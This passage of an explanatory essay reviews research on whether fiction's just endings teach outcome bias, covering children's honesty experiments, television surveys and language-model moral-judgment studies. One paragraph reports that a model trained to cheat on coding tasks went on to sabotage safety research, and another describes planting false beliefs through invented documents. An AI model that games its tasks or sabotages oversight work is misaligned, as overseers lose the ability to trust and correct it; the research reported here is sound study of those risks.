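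The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has long argued that fiction can teach ethics through this kind of detail. First Things' *Martha Nussbaum, Poets’ Defender* quotes her view that Greek drama and Greek philosophy both asked "how human beings should live". Her favourite modern example is Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie, a rich young American, discovers that her husband is having an affair with her best friend, who has married Maggie's father. Maggie wins him back and gets her friend sent away. In *Literature and Ethical Theory*, Nussbaum dwells on a moment before any of this is settled, when Maggie watches her father's shame and her husband wandering through "closed dusky rooms", and finally closes her eyes. A reader absorbed in that scene is thinking about what Maggie owes to people who are suffering, which has little to do with whether she keeps her husband.

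In *Against Ethical Criticism* (1997), the American judge Richard Posner denies that reading literature makes people better. He points out that many cultured Germans served Hitler willingly, and that literature professors don't seem to lead better lives than anyone else. He accepts that novels can help readers understand other people, but replies that experience can too, and that great demagogues understand people very well. He also accuses Nussbaum of choosing novels that already fit her views. He doubts that *King Lear* shows parents they should never depend on their children, since old people who keep control of their money attract swindlers.

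If Posner is right, people learn little about morality from stories, so just-world plots may do little harm, just as great novels do little good. But he is writing mainly about educated adults and ambiguous books. As he says, readers of *The Golden Bowl* are free to side with the adulterers, and Maggie's success doesn't prove those readers wrong. A child hearing a bedtime story has much less room to disagree with it.

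Posner concedes that people who read a lot use literature as "a template for life" and take some of their expectations about others from characters in books. Such a reader could come to expect that honesty will be rewarded without becoming any better or worse at judging honest people. So his scepticism counts against the claim that endings teach moral judgments, but endings could still teach false expectations.

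### Whether the pattern stays in fiction

A learner might judge characters by their endings without judging real people that way, just as children who enjoy stories about talking wolves don't expect the wolves at a zoo to talk. Training pushes a language model to distinguish fables from accident reports, because it penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Suppose a model reads factual accounts of carelessness, 12 per cent of which end badly. If it gives a bad result the 80 per cent probability that would suit a story, its average penalty for predicting the result is about 1.44, using natural logarithms. If it gives a bad result a 12 per cent probability, the average penalty is about 0.37.

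Anthropic similarly contrasts a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play. When the company trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented the other misbehavior. According to Anthropic, this worked because cheating on request no longer implied that the Assistant had a bad character.

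Framing also affects how a model represents facts internally. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a pattern of activity in Google's Gemma 3 models that separated true answers from false ones. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot talks about the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The pattern reversed on questions about that topic, so false answers looked true. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. But the researchers put these texts in the prompt and didn't train the models on them.

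Labels seem to protect a model less during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, for example that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. In some versions, each document began with a warning that it was false. The model could recognise the warnings when asked about them, but they hardly weakened its belief in plausible claims. They did weaken its belief in absurd ones, such as a false law of gravity. When the researchers instead trained the model on chats in which it was told to pretend the claim was true, it stopped believing the claim once they removed that instruction.

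It is hard to say which of these cases a novel resembles. Readers know it is fiction, but nobody tells the model to pretend, and much of what a novel conveys about people is supposed to be true. Models clearly do apply some of what they learn from fiction elsewhere. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that training on fiction helped BERT, an early language model, predict words such as "you" and "could" in Wikipedia articles. That is knowledge of language rather than ethics, but *Story Imprinting* found that assistants trained on stories also took on characters' traits in ordinary chats.

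In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) go further and propose that plot conventions shape a model's answers more as a conversation gets longer. Their paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. They also admit that training on human feedback changes models so much that a particular habit is hard to trace back to stories.

The assumption that a model will keep lessons from fiction separate from real cases is weakest when people describe real events as stories. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their brother did something wrong will usually describe what he did and then what happened, without supplying accident statistics. They ask for a judgment at the point where a fable would give its moral.

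### How often real results mislead

Even if a learner carries the habit into real life, it may not do much damage. Baron and Hershey thought that judging decisions too readily by their outcomes was usually fairly harmless, and worried mainly about cases with serious consequences, such as malpractice suits and elections.

Psychologists have also disagreed about whether research on judging by outcomes shows a mistake. Hershey and Baron complained in 1992 that some of it did not. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rested on a logical error, and that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether this is a bias. That may be enough for a psychologist, but the argument about stories depends on the judgments being wrong. They clearly are when the learner already knows that the captain made the check and condemns her anyway.

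When the learner doesn't know what the captain did, its error depends on the result. In the invented ferry figures, a sinking is a hundred times as likely after a skipped check, so it is much stronger evidence of carelessness than a bad ending is in the invented stories. A learner that applied the stories' rates to ferries would, if anything, be too slow to suspect the captain after a sinking. After a safe arrival, starting from even odds, it would be 81 per cent sure that she had made the check, when the correct figure is almost exactly 50.

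## What stories have taught children and adult readers

Psychologists have tested some of the lessons that story endings might teach. They have run experiments with children, nearly all testing whether a story makes a child more honest. Their studies of adults are mostly surveys, which can show that people who watch or read a lot of fiction hold certain beliefs, but not that fiction caused those beliefs.

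### Piaget's broken cups

Jean Piaget used pairs of short stories to find out how children judge. In the best-known pair, from *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), a boy called John pushes open a door on his way in to dinner. He doesn't know a tray of fifteen cups is behind it, and all the cups break. Another boy, Henry, climbs up to take some jam while his mother is out and breaks one cup. Piaget asked Swiss children which boy was naughtier. Many of the younger ones chose John because he had broken more cups. The children who judged by the damage were about seven on average, and those who judged by what the boys were doing were about nine.

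Piaget thought adults were partly responsible for children judging an act by the damage it does. Most parents are angrier about fifteen broken cups than about one, whatever the child was trying to do, so it's not surprising if their children judge the same way.

Later psychologists found that young children are better at judging by motive than Piaget's stories suggest. In his pairs, the boy with the innocent motive always does more damage, so a child who calls John naughtier may have noticed his motive but given the damage more weight. In 1980 Sharon Nelson varied motive and result separately in stories about a boy who throws a ball, either to play with a friend or to hurt him. The friend either catches it or gets hit, which gives four versions, as with the ferry captain. Even three-year-olds took the boy's motive into account when the story made it plain, although the result also affected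 their judgments.

The order of events in a story also affects how children judge it. Piaget's stories end with the damage. In 1976, the psychologist Diane Ruble and colleagues reported that young children gave more weight to a character's intention if they heard about it after the result. Since most stories put the result last, young children may judge by it partly because they remember it best.

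Piaget's questions show how children judge a story they have just heard, but not where they learned to judge that way. A child who had never heard a fable might still blame the character who broke more cups, because she had seen how her parents react to breakages.

### George Washington and the cherry tree

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested what children learn from a story's ending by reading different stories to different children and watching what they did. The study included 268 children aged three to seven in two Canadian cities. Each child played a game of guessing toys by their sounds. The experimenter then put a new toy behind the child, said not to look at it, and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded. Of the 268 children, 198 peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, read the child a story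 and asked whether they had peeked.

Some children heard *Pinocchio*, in which a puppet's nose grows whenever he lies. Some heard *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which a boy has lied so often that nobody comes to help when a wolf attacks, and it eats him and his sheep. Others heard the legend in which young George Washington admits to cutting down his father's cherry tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. A control group heard *The Tortoise and the Hare*, which has nothing to do with lying.

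Lee and colleagues expected all three stories about honesty to reduce lying, but only the Washington story did so reliably. Children who heard it lied about 18 per cent less than the control group, which the researchers call a modest effect.

Lee and colleagues then read 60 more children a changed version of the story of George Washington and the cherry tree, in which George denies cutting down the tree. His father finds out, takes away his axe and says how disappointed he is. These children were not reliably more honest than the control group. They conclude that stressing the good results of honesty works better than stressing the bad results of lying.

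But the researchers changed George's conduct as well as the ending. This is like replacing the ferry captain who makes the check and arrives with the one who skips it and sinks. Both versions of George's story are just-world plots, and no child heard one in which he confesses and is beaten, or lies and keeps his axe. The children who heard George praised also heard him confess, so either the praise or the confession could have made the difference. The researchers also compared the changed version with the control story rather than directly with the original, and they recruited the 60 children separately.

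The experimenter's instructions may have mattered too. Just before asking about the toy, she told children who had heard the original Washington story to be like George, and told the others not to be like Pinocchio or the boy who cried wolf. In *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested 383 children aged three to six and found that stories in which honesty turns out well had an effect only when someone encouraged the children to be like the hero.

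A later experiment by Angela Evans and Victoria Talwar comes closer to changing only the ending. According to Medical Xpress' *Research provides tips to reduce children's lying* (2024), they told 228 children aged three to eight about a character who breaks a window with a ball. Some heard only that the character confesses. Others heard no confession, but the mother in the story says she would be pleased if her child told the truth. In the full version, she says this, the character confesses, and she praises the child. Children of all ages were most likely to admit to peeking after hearing the full version. The praise may not have been the reason, because the mother also says beforehand that the truth would please her.

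### Repeating the experiment in China and Turkey

In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children* (2025), Sai, Zheng and colleagues tested 108 children aged five and six, all of whom peeked. In one of the Chinese stories they used, Guo Moruo admits to picking flowers and his uncle praises him. In another, Sima Guang falsely says that he has found an easy way to peel walnuts, and his father punishes him. The story about Guo Moruo promoted honesty even though the experimenter didn't tell the children to be like the hero, so such encouragement may not be essential.

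In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) used the Washington story with older Chinese children, aged seven to eleven, and later read the changed version to 50 more. They counted children who never peeked as honest, so their figures depend partly on how many children resisted peeking before they heard any story.

Aydin (2024), in *Do Stories About Lying and Honesty Reduce Lie-Telling Behaviors in Children?*, got a different result with 176 Turkish children aged four and five. Only *Pinocchio* reliably reduced lying. Aydin suggests this is because young children easily understand the growing nose and most children in Turkey already know the story. But Aydin told the stories before the guessing game rather than after it, so *Pinocchio* may have discouraged some children from peeking, leaving them with nothing to lie about. Aydin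 doesn't report how many peeked.

The table shows the percentage of children each team counted as honest. The percentages for Lee and colleagues are approximate, as quoted by Sai and colleagues.

| Experiment | Control group | Honesty praised | Lying punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, ages 3–7, Canada | about 30% | 50% | no reliable change |
| Sai and colleagues, ages 5–6, China | 8% | 36% | 14% |
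| Liang and colleagues, ages 7–11, China | 43% | 79% | 60% (changed Washington story) |
| Aydin, ages 4–5, Turkey | 38% | 50% | 72% (*Pinocchio*), 56% (*The Boy Who Cried Wolf*) |

Stories in which honesty was praised made a reliable difference in the Canadian and Chinese experiments, and *Pinocchio* did in the Turkish one. The other differences from the control groups could be due to chance. But most of them were in the right direction, and with groups of 36 to 50 children, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect from a story about a punished liar.

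Sai and colleagues also mention two less successful attempts. In Romania, neither kind of story increased confessions. In Singapore, stories of rewarded honesty worked at ages three and four but not at five and six. NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025) explains that the older children may have found it harder to apply the lesson to themselves because the characters were animals with human traits. Sai and colleagues suspect instead that the Singapore control group was unusually honest.

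A story in which honesty is praised probably makes some children more willing to confess a few minutes later. These experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the following week.

### Whether the children learned a motive

A child who confesses because George's father was pleased may have learned only that honesty is rewarded. The pattern in Canada and China fits a child who thinks this way. She has already peeked and wants to know what will happen if she confesses. The Washington story gives her reason to expect that the adult will be pleased. *Pinocchio* gives her only a warning about lying, and for all she knows, confessing will get her into trouble too. Sai and colleagues think this kind of fear explains why their story about Sima Guang had so little effect.

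Another test in the same paper suggests otherwise. The experimenter told some children, who heard no story, that she would be happy if they told the truth. Of the 35 who had peeked, 5 confessed. In a group that heard both the story about Guo Moruo and the promise, 13 of 35 confessed. If children confessed only to please the adult, the promise alone should have worked nearly as well. They may have been copying Guo Moruo, or the story may have made the promise easier to believe. The experimenter also spent longer with the children who heard the story, which may have made a difference.

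Liang and colleagues discuss a simpler way of learning from endings. Drawing on Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, they say that children of seven and eight believe an act is bad if it leads to punishment. If so, a story about a punished liar should work especially well at this age. In their experiment, that story had no reliable effect on whether seven- and eight-year-olds lied, but the story about praise did. The children may well have agreed that lying was wrong and lied anyway, since many people do things they disapprove of.

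None of these experiments tested whether children still own up when they know that nobody will praise them, which is one way to find out whether they learned a motive.

### Television and belief in a just world

Much of the research on adults comes from cultivation theory, which the American communication researcher George Gerbner developed. Gerbner thought that messages repeated across television programmes shape how people see the world, so heavy viewers should come to think that the world is like television. His best-known example is the "mean world" belief that you can't be too careful in dealing with people, which heavy viewers might get from seeing so much violence. But most television detectives also catch the murderer, so the same viewers might come to believe that people get what they deserve.

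*Fictional Narratives Cultivate Just-World Beliefs* (Appel, 2008) reports surveys of 128 people in Germany and 387 in Austria. People who said they watched more fiction on television believed more strongly in a just world. Those who watched more television overall were more inclined to see the world as mean and frightening. The link between fiction and just-world belief is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of watching a lot of television.

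The causation could still run the other way, since people who already think life is fair may enjoy just endings more and watch more fiction. Appel surveyed each group only once, so the data can't show whether the belief or the viewing came first. He told Psychology Today (2008) that it would be more surprising if media shaped such a basic belief than if fiction changed attitudes to seat belts.

*The Cultivation of Idealistic Moral Expectations* (Bilandzic, Schnell and Sukalla, 2019) reports a University of Augsburg survey of which television programmes might explain just-world belief. The researchers expected crime drama to be linked to the belief, because its plots usually end with justice done. They put Appel's questions to 520 German adults, whose average answer was 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly towards the view that the world is not just. The amount of crime drama they watched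 had no detectable link with their scores. Total viewing time had a borderline link, and each extra hour a day went with a score only about 0.06 higher.

People who said they were easily absorbed in films and series believed more strongly in a just world. Each extra point on a seven-point absorption scale was associated with a score 0.21 points higher on the belief scale. Bilandzic and colleagues suggest that one gripping story may strengthen this belief more than many half-watched ones. They find it at least as plausible that people with hopeful moral expectations are drawn to stories. One of their results favours this second explanation. If viewers were learning from crime drama, those who become absorbed should learn more from the same amount of it, but the researchers found no sign of that.

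Viewers may not notice much of a just-world pattern on television. The researchers gave a separate sample of 291 people a description of a world in which people usually get what they deserve and injustice is the exception, then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how typical this was of different programmes. Crime drama scored 4.43 and television as a whole 4.10, barely above the midpoint. These ratings measure impressions rather than actual plots, but they give little support to the idea that television constantly teaches people to expect justice.

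### Reading fiction early in life

What people read seems to be linked to their beliefs about society. *Reading fiction early in life is associated with a more complex worldview* (Sanchez, 2022) summarises four studies in which Nicholas Buttrick, Erin Westgate and Shigehiro Oishi asked Americans what they read now and what they had read when they were young. In the second study, of 2,243 university students, those who read more literary fiction, either now or early in life, believed less in the legitimacy of the existing social order. In two later samples, of 1,514 and 1,401 adults, people who had read more fiction when young were also more sceptical of that order.

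The measure of legitimacy combined just-world belief with beliefs about hard work, social mobility and differences in status. A student could score low by doubting that poor people can get rich while still thinking that honesty is usually rewarded. So the result doesn't directly contradict Appel's, but it weakens the case that fiction in general leads people to see life as fair.

The kind of fiction may matter more than the amount. In the first study, of 369 adults, those who had read more romance novels when young tended to prefer simpler explanations of people's behaviour. Romances nearly always end happily, while literary novels often don't, so readers of the two might form different expectations. But the study relied on adults' memories of their early reading. The researchers also acknowledge that people who already liked complicated explanations may have chosen more complicated books,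 and a child's family and schooling could influence both the books and the beliefs.

### False facts from a story

*Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reports an experiment on adults, though it concerned facts rather than morals. Most of the 81 participants read *The Kidnapping*, a 19-page story about a student whose family and friends stage his abduction. The characters make sixteen remarks about the real world, and eight of these were false in each version of the story, such as a claim that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. The other participants read a story with none of these remarks. Half of all the participants answered questions about the facts immediately, and the other half two weeks later.

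Readers who had read a false claim agreed less with the truth than the comparison group did. The difference on a nine-point scale was 0.34 immediately and 0.61 after two weeks. These readers were also less sure of their answers at first, but their confidence was about normal two weeks later. Appel and Richter explain this as a sleeper effect, in which readers at first discount a claim because they know it came from a story, but forget its source before they forget the claim itself.

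The evidence that the influence grew is weaker than the evidence that it existed. Different people answered at the two times, and each group had only 29 readers of *The Kidnapping*. The increase of 0.27 for false claims is only about one and a half times its standard error, so on its own it could be due to chance. The gap between the false claims and the true ones did grow by a statistically reliable amount, from 0.34 to 0.76, but part of that growth came from readers agreeing slightly more with the true claims.

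Even without the growth, the experiment shows that some of what people read in a story affects their beliefs about the world, even when they know it is fiction. That is one step in the argument about endings. But a character in *The Kidnapping* states each false claim outright, whereas a fable can leave readers to infer from its events that careless people come to harm. Readers may be worse at picking up an unstated lesson, or they may pick it up more easily because there is no statement to disagree with.

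### Outcome bias after reading stories

None of these researchers measured outcome bias. The surveys measured whether people expect justice, and most of the experiments with children recorded whether they told the truth. Aydin describes an experiment by Talwar and colleagues that came closest to measuring moral judgment. Children aged four to seven who heard a story that showed honesty in a good light rated the character's truth-telling more favourably than those who heard one that showed lying in a bad light. But the stories differed in more than their outcomes, as did the two versions of the George Washington story.

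Appel and Richter came close to testing whether a story changes what readers expect. They gave readers a questionnaire about belief in a just world, but only to fill the time between the story and the questions about facts. They hadn't chosen the stories for their endings either.

A direct test of outcome bias would give some people a series of just-world stories and others a series in which characters often don't get what they deserve. Everyone would then rate the physician in the bypass case, with half of each group reading that the patient lived and half that he died. If just-world stories teach people to judge decisions by their results, the outcome effect should be larger in the group that read them.

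Suppose the outcome effect in such an experiment is normally 0.8 (Cohen's d) and the just-world stories raise it to 1.0. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need about 780 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 3,100 in all, more than took part in any of the studies above. Adults have also already heard thousands of stories, so even if a few more made no difference to how they judged the physician, the stories they heard as children might have.

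## Whether language models judge actions by how they turn out

Outcome bias is easier to test in language models than in people. A researcher can give a model the same case a hundred times, changing only the ending and clearing the conversation after each answer. Psychologists can't make adults forget the stories they grew up with, and they need thousands of people to detect a small change in outcome bias.

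*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) tests whether language models judge actions by how they turn out, using Kneer and Skoczeń's story about Ms Russel, a farmer who decides that no flood is coming. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Google's Gemini Pro. The companies have long since replaced these 2023 models, but the experiment tests the question directly.

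### One ending at a time

Each model first estimated how likely a flood was. It then learned either that the river had stayed low or that it had flooded, and gave six ratings: the chance of a flood, how much reason Ms Russel had to expect one, and how reckless, negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment she was. People had gone through the same steps in the original experiment. The researchers told the models to answer only in numbers, without explanation.

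GPT-4, Claude and Llama gave higher ratings on all six questions when the river flooded. The effect of the outcome ranged from d = 1.43 to d = 5.97 in these models, while the largest effect among people was 0.83. Gemini's ratings differed reliably only on the two questions about how likely a flood was, but those effects were large (3.00 and 2.70).

Many of the answers were unusable. Out of 100 attempts each, GPT-4 produced 99 valid sets of ratings, Claude 77, Llama 54 and Gemini 28. The rest contained too many numbers, too few or none. Llama and Gemini sometimes gave a number between 10 and 70 on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted. Llama's estimates differed between the two groups even before it was given the outcome (d = 0.60), when nothing yet distinguished the groups. This may be chance, or different kinds of runs may have failed after each ending, leaving valid runs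 that were no longer comparable.

Almeida and colleagues also didn't use the version of the story in which an expert estimates the risk, so the outcome effect may be only partly outcome bias, as with human readers.

### Why the models' effects look so large

Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the answers, so the same difference gives a larger d when the answers vary less. Suppose the average blame rating is 4 when the river stays low and 5 when it floods. If people's answers have a spread of 1.6, d is about 0.6. If a model's answers have a spread of 0.2, d is 5.

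Early chat models often gave nearly the same answer every time. For *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), researchers asked a GPT model to choose between money and a kiss from a movie star. The model chose the kiss in all 520 runs of one version of the question and all 520 of another, while people split about evenly. If a model always gave one rating after a good outcome and a slightly higher one after a bad outcome, d would be infinite.

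In the flood experiment, the average spread was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people, so the same raw difference would give the models a d about 1.8 times as large. Dividing by 1.8 reduces the three models' effects to between about 0.8 and 3.2. The smallest is then about equal to the largest human effect, and the largest is still about four times that human effect. The correction is rough because it applies one average spread to every model and question. If Claude's answers varied less than the average, its raw differences were smaller than the correction suggests.

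The spread of a model's answers also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words. Almeida and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature above the default because earlier GPT models' answers had varied so little. People's answers vary because people disagree, whereas a hundred answers from GPT-4 all come from one model. For these reasons, the number of points a rating moves is a better measure than d for comparing models with people.

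### Both endings together

In a second experiment, the models saw both outcomes before rating anything and no longer made an estimate beforehand. When people see both outcomes, the outcome effect mostly disappears, except on blame and punishment. GPT-4 followed the same pattern. It rated the two farmers about equally on risk, recklessness and negligence, but gave the one whose workers drowned more blame and punishment. It also put the chance of a flood at 50 per cent for both farmers in all 99 valid runs, which looks more like a default answer than an estimate.

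Claude's effects shrank on some questions and grew on others, as the table shows.

| Claude 2.1's rating | One ending (d) | Both endings (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect a flood | 5.97 | 1.76 |
| Recklessness | 5.21 | 1.92 |
| Negligence | 5.77 | 1.73 |
| Blame | 4.47 | 6.37 |
| Punishment | 2.86 | 5.62 |

Llama's effects grew on every question except the one about how much reason Ms Russel had to expect a flood. Gemini showed no reliable difference between the farmers, but only 27 of its answers were valid.

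Kneer and Machery would regard GPT-4's harsher rating of the farmer's negligence as a performance error, because the difference disappeared when the model could compare the two cases. But a model that gives both sets of ratings in one reply can make the numbers match, as people can. The four models also disagreed so much that a result from one is weak evidence about the others, and even weaker evidence about their successors.

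### What newer models take into account

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether newer models judge actions by their results, although they varied things other than the results. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave 12 models cases in which two patients need the same kidney, and one of them has drunk heavily, smoked, taken drugs or eaten badly. On a five-point scale, the models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour at 4.43 on average, compared with 4.42 for people. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, but the models usually chose to allocate it at random.

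The patient is equally ill in every version, so this isn't a test of outcome bias. But the researchers also varied whether the patient knew about the health risks, could easily have found out, or had no way of knowing. The models reduced their responsibility ratings for uninformed patients more than people did. They gave a lot of weight to what the patient knew, which a judge who went only by results would ignore.

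Newer models' choices also depend on more than the number of lives saved. *CORDA* (2026) used four scenarios in which one person's death would save five, and the models' choices changed with how directly the character would cause that death. The paper suggests this may be a trained habit of avoiding anything that resembles direct harm. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), following a written approval rule would let an absent person suffer a loss, and whether the models held back depended on the rule rather than the harm. Both studies tested what a model would choose to do, which may differ from how it judges somebody else afterwards.

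Sauter and Schirmer (2026) found in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* that consequences still affect models' judgments. They altered dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, vividly describing the suffering it would relieve, or replacing strangers with family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. On average, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect of the three changes on models and the smallest on the 132 people surveyed. The character can expect these benefits before choosing, so a model that counts them is judging ex ante, as a prospectivist would want.

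Some evidence suggests that the best models can identify the considerations that matter in a moral dilemma. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should cover. Three leading models included 84 to 89 per cent of the points on philosophers' lists. Consequences, harm or benefit accounted for 36 per cent of the points that only the philosophers listed and 15 per cent of those that only the models listed, so the models don't seem to focus unusually heavily on consequences. But their judgments may not match their lists. Baron and Hershey's participants let outcomes affect their judgments even though they said outcomes shouldn't count.

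### How a bad ending could still affect the verdict

An action's outcome could affect a model's moral judgment through emotion. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated passages before moral questions. After unpleasant passages, such as a description of a foul smell, Qwen3-4B, a small model, was over 20 percentage points more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no reliable change on the same test. The researchers left out very upsetting events, such as a death in the family, and didn't vary the outcomes of the actions. But if a description of a bad smell can make a small model judge more harshly, a bad outcome such as a drowning might too.

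Letting a model reason before it answers may not prevent this. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), researchers steered models towards anger and then asked them about blame and punishment in legal cases. When the researchers steered by altering the models' internal activity, anger tended to make the models harsher when they reasoned first. Without reasoning, the effect sometimes shrank or reversed.

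Language models that grade other models' answers may overlook broken reasoning and check only whether the final answer is correct, a fault that closely resembles outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists it among known biases. The grader is given the faulty steps, just as a reader of the ferry story is told that the captain skipped the check. But the fault concerns arithmetic and logic, and a model could have it without blaming a captain for bad luck.

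Real events pose a further problem, because a model's training data may include how they ended. *HindsightBench* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to suggest trades as if it were September 2008, using the economic data of the time. The model can draw on what it learned in training about the months that followed, and removing the names doesn't fully prevent this. A user who asks whether a banker acted sensibly that September may therefore get an answer that depends on the crash, even if the question doesn't mention it.

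The wording of a test can also change the result. Oh and Demberg (2025) showed in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. The role a model is given also matters. Almeida and colleagues told their models to answer as an artificial intelligence, while Hosseini and colleagues had theirs play participants in a study. Toubia and colleagues built imitations of their individual participants and tested these on held-back questions, including the bypass case. An imitation that rates the physician lower after a death may simply have predicted a person's answer correctly, and the same model could answer differently when a user wants its own opinion.

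### Before and after chat fine-tuning

If models do judge actions by their results, comparing base models with finished assistants could help show when in training this starts, because base models have been trained on fiction but not yet influenced by human raters. The flood experiment can't make this comparison, since all four of its models were finished assistants. Researchers have compared base and tuned models on a related tendency, the Knobe effect.

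In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe described how people are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful. In his story, the chairman of a company approves a new programme to increase profits. He knows that it will also affect the environment, and says he doesn't care. When the programme harms the environment, 82 per cent of people say the chairman harmed it intentionally. When it helps the environment, only 23 per cent say he helped it intentionally. Almeida and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and Gemini called the harm intentional every time and never called the help intentional.

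The Knobe effect shows a good or bad result influencing a judgment about someone's state of mind, as happens when readers decide that Ms Russel should have expected the flood. It isn't outcome bias, because the chairman knows what will happen, so luck plays no part, and knowingly causing harm is a different act from knowingly doing good. Some researchers don't consider the effect a mistake.

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested for the effect using 80 short scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. Models rated intentionality from 0 (not intentional) to 10 (fully intentional), and each model answered every scenario 283 times. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones. Size is how many adjustable numbers the network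 has, in billions.

| Model | Size | Gap in the base model | Gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | −0.05 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | −0.09 | 3.08 |
| Mistral | 7 | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.39 | 6.07 |

Every tuned model had a clear gap, and the base models had little or none. The gaps are in raw points, so a narrow spread of ratings can't inflate them. In an earlier study, 22 people who rated some of the same scenarios showed a gap of 3.15.

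The base models may not have used the scale properly, however. In each run, Raimondi and colleagues averaged a model's ratings over 40 scenarios, and for the three main base models those averages had a spread of about 0.6 between runs. If the 40 ratings vary independently, the spread of a single rating is about 0.6 × √40, or 3.8 points. Whole numbers picked at random from 0 to 10 have a spread of about 3.2. A base model with ratings this scattered could have learned the Knobe effect from its training text without showing much of it.

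### What the layer-patching test shows

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to find where in the tuned models the effect arises. These models pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers and hands it on to the next. A base model and its tuned version have the same layers, so researchers can move the list from one to the other:

1. They ran a scenario through the base model and recorded its list of numbers at one layer.
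2. They ran the same scenario through the tuned model and replaced its list at that layer with the one from the base model.
3. They let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the job and recorded the rating.
4. They repeated this for every scenario and every layer, and calculated the gap for each layer.

At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to zero in Llama, from 1.67 to zero in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that tuning introduces the effect, that a few middle-to-late layers carry it, and that replacing the numbers removes it with little other damage. Average scores on four standard tests fell by about one percentage point or less in Llama and Mistral, and by 1.5 points in Gemma.

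The test supports the claim about tuning better than the claim about location. Replacing the whole list discards everything the earlier tuned layers have done, so the effect could have built up gradually across many of them. The patch also seems to undo much more than one bias. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Mistral scored 59.5 per cent before tuning, 53.4 after it and 59.3 with the patch. On a test of truthfulness, the patch lowered its score by almost ten points, most of the way back to the base model's. If the patch makes the model behave like the base model, it should remove the Knobe effect along with much else the model learned in tuning.

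Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) also point to chat fine-tuning in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Their first study compared 285 Americans with four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people, usually favouring doing nothing over acting. A second study found that most models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. The researchers then compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably came from turning the models into chatbots.

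Neither team measured outcome bias, which could have a different origin. Tuning also doesn't consistently make models' judgments more like people's. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of GPT-3.5, of which only the later had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The later version agreed with people slightly more often about what caused an event (41 per cent of stories against 38), but less often about whether an act was permissible (20 per cent against 32). The margins of error are wide, and the researchers' list of moral factors didn't include whether things turned out well.

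### Sources other than stories

Even if a current model showed a clear outcome effect, the effect might not come from fiction. Models also learn from many other texts that connect carelessness with disaster, and news is probably the largest source. News reports cover ferries that capsize, but rarely those that sail safely with their doors open, as the Pride did. News can also introduce hindsight bias. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can spot wording that biases readers, includes a category for articles that present an outcome as obvious all along, with phrases such as "they should have known".

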